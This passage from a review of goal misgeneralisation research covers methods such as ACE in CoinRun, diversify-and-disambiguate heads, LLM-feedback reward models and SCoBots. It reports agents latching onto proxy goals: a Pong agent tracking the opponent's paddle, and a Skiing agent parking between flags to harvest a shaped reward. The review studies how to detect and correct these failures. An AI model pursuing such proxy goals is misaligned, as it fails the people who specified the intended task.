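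| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does well on the first data set because its built-in preference happens to suit that case, so testing it only there would make it look like a solution. Invariant risk minimization succeeds on both data sets because the labels show which feature's reliability changes between environments. Such labels wouldn't help in the corridor if the coin and the lamp were at the same end in every environment, because both features would be equally reliable.

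### Deciding what the agent may forget

A list of possible goals can supply the missing information. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal bisimulation representation contains everything that causally affects the reward, so it also works for other rewards that depend on the same things. They trained an encoder while a robot learned to walk, then froze it, and it was good enough for learning to stand and run. But they say it would not work for picking up objects, because it would have learned to ignore them.

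A designer who expects the robot to pick things up could include that goal in the metric from the start. With possible rewards R_1, …, R_k, one would replace the reward difference with the largest difference under any of them:

max over k of |R_k(s, a) − R_k(u, a)|

If the agent has a list of possible goals, two states merge only if none of those goals ever requires the agent to distinguish them. Adding a penalty for breaking the vase would keep the vase in the representation, while the agent could still ignore the clouds. A longer list makes the agent less likely to discard something important, but it also lets the agent discard less, and if the list contained every possible reward, no two states would merge.

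Designers can also use prior knowledge to decide what an agent should keep. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) removes reward from the metric and treats states as similar if they develop in similar ways under the same actions. This suits an agent that will receive its goals later, but it assumes that only differences in how states change matter. The colour of a house never changes, so the representation could lose it even if a later goal depends on it. OCCAM assumes that objects matter and backgrounds don't, which was true in Pong but not on the river.

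People can supply extra information about the data, such as when and where each example was recorded, or notes on features that might mislead. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses this information to divide the data into groups, so that how well unreliable features predict the label differs as much as possible between groups. It then penalises the learner for relying on those features. This works only if the extra information is related to the changes in reliability, so someone still has to choose what to record.

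A designer who can't tell whether a feature will matter risks either keeping too much information or discarding a feature the agent needs. Collecting more training levels reduces the first risk. For a given amount of information about the level, having four times as many levels halves the upper limit on how much the agent can lose by memorising them. But more levels of the same kind don't restore a feature that the encoder has discarded.

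## How can an agent that has the features act on the right one?

An agent that represents the locations of both the coin and the lamp can still walk to the lamp instead of the coin, because its training data fit both goals equally well. Choosing the right goal requires something from outside those data. Researchers have tried labelled examples, a person's answer to a single question, a language model's general knowledge, and manual edits to which features the agent can use.

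### Birds on the wrong background

Image classifiers offer the clearest evidence that a network often has the right feature while relying on the wrong one. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite pictures, where most waterbirds had water behind them and most landbirds had land. They varied how often bird and background matched in training, and tested each network on the usual backgrounds and on plain grey ones. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of test pictures it classified worst.

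| Training pictures in which bird and background match | Usual backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

For the network in the last row, training never favoured using the bird over the background, and the network did worse than chance when the two conflicted. When the background was removed, it recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained only on images with grey backgrounds.

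These networks had been pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, which may have given them the bird features. The researchers also trained smaller networks on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the halves always matched, the networks relied on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A simple probe could still recover the bottom half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When 1% of the training images broke the match, the probe succeeded on the cars and trucks too.

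Kirichenko and colleagues propose *deep feature reweighting*, which keeps the feature extractor unchanged. They replace only the last layer, which turns features into an answer, and train the new one on a small set of examples in which the misleading feature no longer predicts the label. On the bird images, accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points in both cases because the misleading feature had helped on typical pictures.

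A new last layer can only reweight the features it receives from earlier layers. For example, standard image networks tend to classify by texture, whereas people rely on shape. Retraining only the last layer on images stripped of their texture raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

Here the labelled, balanced examples determine which feature the model uses. In the corridor, the equivalent is to retrain only the actor, using correctly rewarded episodes where the coin and the lamp are apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method also needs such episodes, though it can find rare ones by itself. But a designer often has no reward to give in the new situations.

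### Two rewards for one game

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) started with levels of the CoinRun game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end. Their method learns reward functions first and then a policy.

The agent starts in the ordinary levels and records whether each situation brought reward. Each record is two successive images, to show movement, with a grey bar on top to mark the action. The agent then explores 50 new levels, where the coin is in random places and it receives no reward. It moves mainly right and saves what it observes in the first 50 steps of each level. The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) compares the two sets of records and produces two reward functions. Both fit the rewards from the ordinary levels but give different scores in the new ones. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other reaching the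 coin.

A person can then pick the right function by looking at two pictures, each showing a situation that a different function scores highly. This choice provides one bit of information. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward. The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent that gets no answer and maximises the average of the two functions. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved.

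| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, with the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| With the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

The first row shows how many coins an agent hits by accident. The ordinarily trained agent beat random moves by under 4 points, a gain that could come entirely from dodging monsters better. The agent trained with the chosen reward beat random moves by 16 points. In one level, it turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall.

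The paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, seems too strong for an agent that misses the coin in 28% of levels. Some of those misses may come from a lack of skill, since a level can be hard to finish wherever the coin is. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward with the coin moved, so we can't tell how much the new agents could still improve. Unlike the ordinary agent, the new agents also had extra practice in the new levels.

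The prudent agent needed no human answer, but it was helped by a game in which it could often collect the coin on its way to the end and so satisfy both rewards. In the corridor, an episode stops as soon as the agent reaches either end. If the coin and the lamp are at opposite ends, the average reward is 0.5 at each, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. Averaging therefore helps when the candidate goals are compatible, but otherwise someone has to choose between them.

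The method also assumes that the designer has access to the new situations before the agent has to perform in them, and that the goals call for different behavior there. Armstrong and colleagues had 50 such levels, but a designer who hadn't thought of moving the coin would have had none.

### Training two heads to disagree

ACE was proprietary in 2023, so the CoinRun paper doesn't explain how the algorithm finds its second hypothesis. A similar method for classifiers was already public. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use one network with several heads, all of which must give the right answers on the labelled training data. The network also receives unlabelled examples from the new situation, and a second term in the loss pushes the heads apart on those:

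L = Σ_i (error of head i on the training data) + λ₁·Σ_(i≠j) I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) + λ₂·Σ_i D(ŷ_i)

where ŷ_i is head i's answer on an unlabelled example, and I is the mutual information between two heads' answers. D penalises a head whose answers are distributed differently from what the designer expects. Without it, a head could escape the second term by giving the same answer to every new example.

Rewarding disagreement alone can go wrong, though it seems easier. Suppose the heads must output a direction to go, and the coin and the lamp are independent in the unlabelled corridors.

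| Answers of the two heads in the new corridors | How often they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both towards the lamp | 0% | 1 bit |
| One towards the lamp, the other away from it | 100% | 1 bit |
| One towards the lamp, the other towards the coin | 50% | 0 bits |

The two heads in the middle row always disagree, even though both depend only on the lamp. Mutual information is lowest for the last pair of heads, which use different features.

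Lee and colleagues then need to choose a head. The method that needs the fewest labels is to label the new examples on which the heads disagree most, because an example on which they agree doesn't help choose between them. In one test, a single label was enough. Other options are to label new examples at random or to ask a person to look at maps of the image regions that each head depends on.

The researchers tested this on the bird pictures after removing every mismatched picture from the labelled data. With two heads, accuracy on the worst group was 82.4%. Two networks trained independently reached 34.8%, and choosing the better of the two by the same procedure gave 36.0%. Independent training tends to find the same easy feature twice, which left no useful choice between the networks. The method also did better with 4 labels from the new situation than last-layer retraining did with 128.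 When a task already includes some exceptions, the advantage can disappear. On the ordinary version of the blond-hair task, the method reached 55.0% on the worst group, while a method that gives extra weight to the examples a first network got wrong reached 81.1%. Both used labels for the rare groups to tune their settings.

This loss does not depend on what the designer wants. If a rug also always lay at the coin's end, two heads might learn the lamp and the rug, and no number of labels would then produce a head for the coin. More heads make this less likely. In a toy task with points on a plane, 20 heads covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fit the data, but most of the experiments used two heads.

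### How often do the goals come apart?

The loss also assumes that the features are independent in the new situations. Suppose the coin and the lamp are at different ends in only 10% of the new corridors. A coin head and a lamp head that are both exactly right then agree 90% of the time, and their answers share 0.53 bits of information. The loss penalizes this shared information, so training can reduce the loss by making the heads disagree about corridors where the coin and the lamp are at the same end.

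*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem and presents a version of ACE. It defines the *mix rate* as the share of new examples on which the candidate concepts differ. The method of Lee and colleagues works best at a mix rate of about 50%. A related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) maximizes disagreement, so it suits a mix rate of 100%. ACE needs only a lower bound on the mix rate.

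With two heads, there are two ways to disagree. For each unlabelled example x, ACE calculates how likely each of them is, for instance

p(first head left, second head right | x) = p₁(left | x) · p₂(right | x)

The method picks the examples with the highest values and trains the heads to disagree on them more confidently. With 100 new corridors and a lower bound of 10%, it would pick five for each way of disagreeing and leave the other 90 alone. The heads start out almost alike, and small accidental differences grow into separate concepts. If the lower bound is correct, a pair of heads that matches the true concepts has the lowest possible loss.

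Across six image and text tasks, ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the mix rate was 10% and did worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above and poorly below that. So the designer still has to know roughly how often the goals diverge, although the researchers describe a way to estimate this without labels. Knowing the rate probably matters a great deal in a platform game, because the agent reaches neither the coin nor the wall in most frames, so two candidate rewards differ on very few of them. The 2025 experiments use classifiers, so they do not show how well the published version would do in CoinRun.

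Other researchers have found the same dependence on the new data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* finds that methods of this type are highly sensitive to the data distribution. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate set of unlabelled examples, which makes the idea easier to apply. But it's hard to see how that approach could work in the corridor, where a coin head and a lamp head agree on every training image.

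### Concept extrapolation

The name ACE refers to a wider idea, concept extrapolation, which Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define in *Concept Extrapolation* as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow context and extending it safely to a more general one. In their example, people used to define death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. A police robot trained on that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons, because surgery has separated these features. People had to decide which of them they had meant by death.

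Franklin and colleagues call this separation *model splintering*. They argue that it can happen to every concept that isn't purely mathematical, since such concepts refer to bundles of correlated features. "Success" in CoinRun splinters in this way when the coin moves. In the terms that Daniels and colleagues use, the aim is a classifier that agrees with the human concept C in the new situations, so it should minimise

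ε = probability, in the new situations, that the classifier's answer differs from C(x)

while receiving labels only from the old ones. They accept that this is impossible to guarantee when several concepts fitted the old labels perfectly. Their method therefore aims first for a set of candidates that includes C, and leaves the choice for later.

Two pictures were enough to choose between a coin and a wall, but a picture of a patient on an operating table would not have settled whether death should mean a stopped heart or a dead brain. Franklin and colleagues note that parliaments spend much of their time on such questions. Someone also has to notice that a concept has splintered. They recommend continued training after deployment and regular tests on unfamiliar data, but their primer argues from examples and reports no experiments.

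### Asking a language model

A language model is trained on text about both cheese and corners, so it might detect a confusion that the designer missed. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, using the mouse that goes to the top right corner of a maze. They trained the mouse for 50 million steps with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using region sizes from 1 (always the same place) to 10. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and 300 recorded runs, and prompted it to describe how the training might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the response identified that the mouse could not tell the cheese from its location.

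The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere, without reward, and recorded 158 runs. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs and gave its preference. From the preferences, the researchers trained a reward model R that predicts

probability that GPT-4 prefers run 1 = e^(R(1)) / (e^(R(1)) + e^(R(2)))

where R(1) and R(2) are the total rewards the model assigns to the two runs. Finally, the mouse went back to its original mazes for another 25 million steps, with R in place of the real reward.

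For seven of the ten region sizes, the mouse then found cheese in new places more often than a mouse trained on the real reward throughout. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, and a better language model would not have changed that, because the mouse did its final training in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner. In those mazes, a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner still produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues' agent instead trained on its chosen reward in the new levels, where the candidate rewards differ. At small region sizes, mixing R equally with the real reward also removed the benefit.

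The choice depends on the written description of the task, which told GPT-4 that the goal was the cheese, and on whatever GPT-4 knew about mazes. The researchers also contributed by acting on the position of the cheese, which is one of eight possible problems in the answer they print. The others include moving walls, irregular shapes and fake cheese.

This kind of feedback adds its own errors. In a test on 100 runs, half of which reached the cheese, GPT-4 judged 77% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It also preferred the second run in 56% of pairs and the first in 43%, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. When the reward model clearly preferred one run, it agreed with GPT-4 at least 95% of the time, but it missed almost half of GPT-4's clear preferences. These figures compare the reward model only with GPT-4's labels, so they would not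 reveal a mistake that GPT-4 makes consistently.

More encouragingly, GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, and in all of those the cheese was within three moves. A supervisor evidently doesn't need to be good at a task to improve an agent's goal in it.

### Taking the opponent out of Pong

All these methods leave the network's features unlabelled. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces agents, called SCoBots, that must choose actions from features people can read. A *concept bottleneck* is a layer in which every number has a stated meaning, and SCoBots have two. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second contains relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these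 relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, so people can follow the branches that led to any move.

This is how the researchers discovered the shortcut in Pong: the tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The built-in opponent follows the ball, and their heights have a 99.6% correlation. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle more reliable to track. When the researchers hid the opponent but let it keep playing, both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play, so the bottleneck did not cause the shortcut.

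Maps of the image regions that mattered to the agents' decisions, a common way to inspect deep agents, had failed to reveal this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for in a good player. Such maps show which parts of an image a network is sensitive to, but not how it uses the information. Lee and colleagues suggest using them to choose between heads. This limitation is a reason for caution, although in their example the two heads clearly depended on different halves of the image.

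Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent fixed the problem. The new agent played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden. This fix relies on a person's judgement that the agent doesn't need the opponent's paddle. That judgement was correct in Pong, where an agent can win with steep shots that are hard to return, but it would be wrong in a game that requires aiming away from the opponent.

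The approach depends on someone listing the right concepts in advance. Delfosse and colleagues extracted the objects from the console's memory almost perfectly. When they introduced errors by hiding 5% of objects and shifting positions by a few pixels, agents with a neural network in place of the tree did noticeably worse in only one of nine games. But the lists don't include the layout of a maze, so an agent that has to navigate one would lack a feature it needs.

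The same readable concepts let people write extra rewards, but these rewards can create new proxy goals. In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags, but the game rewards this only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them and stay there, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.
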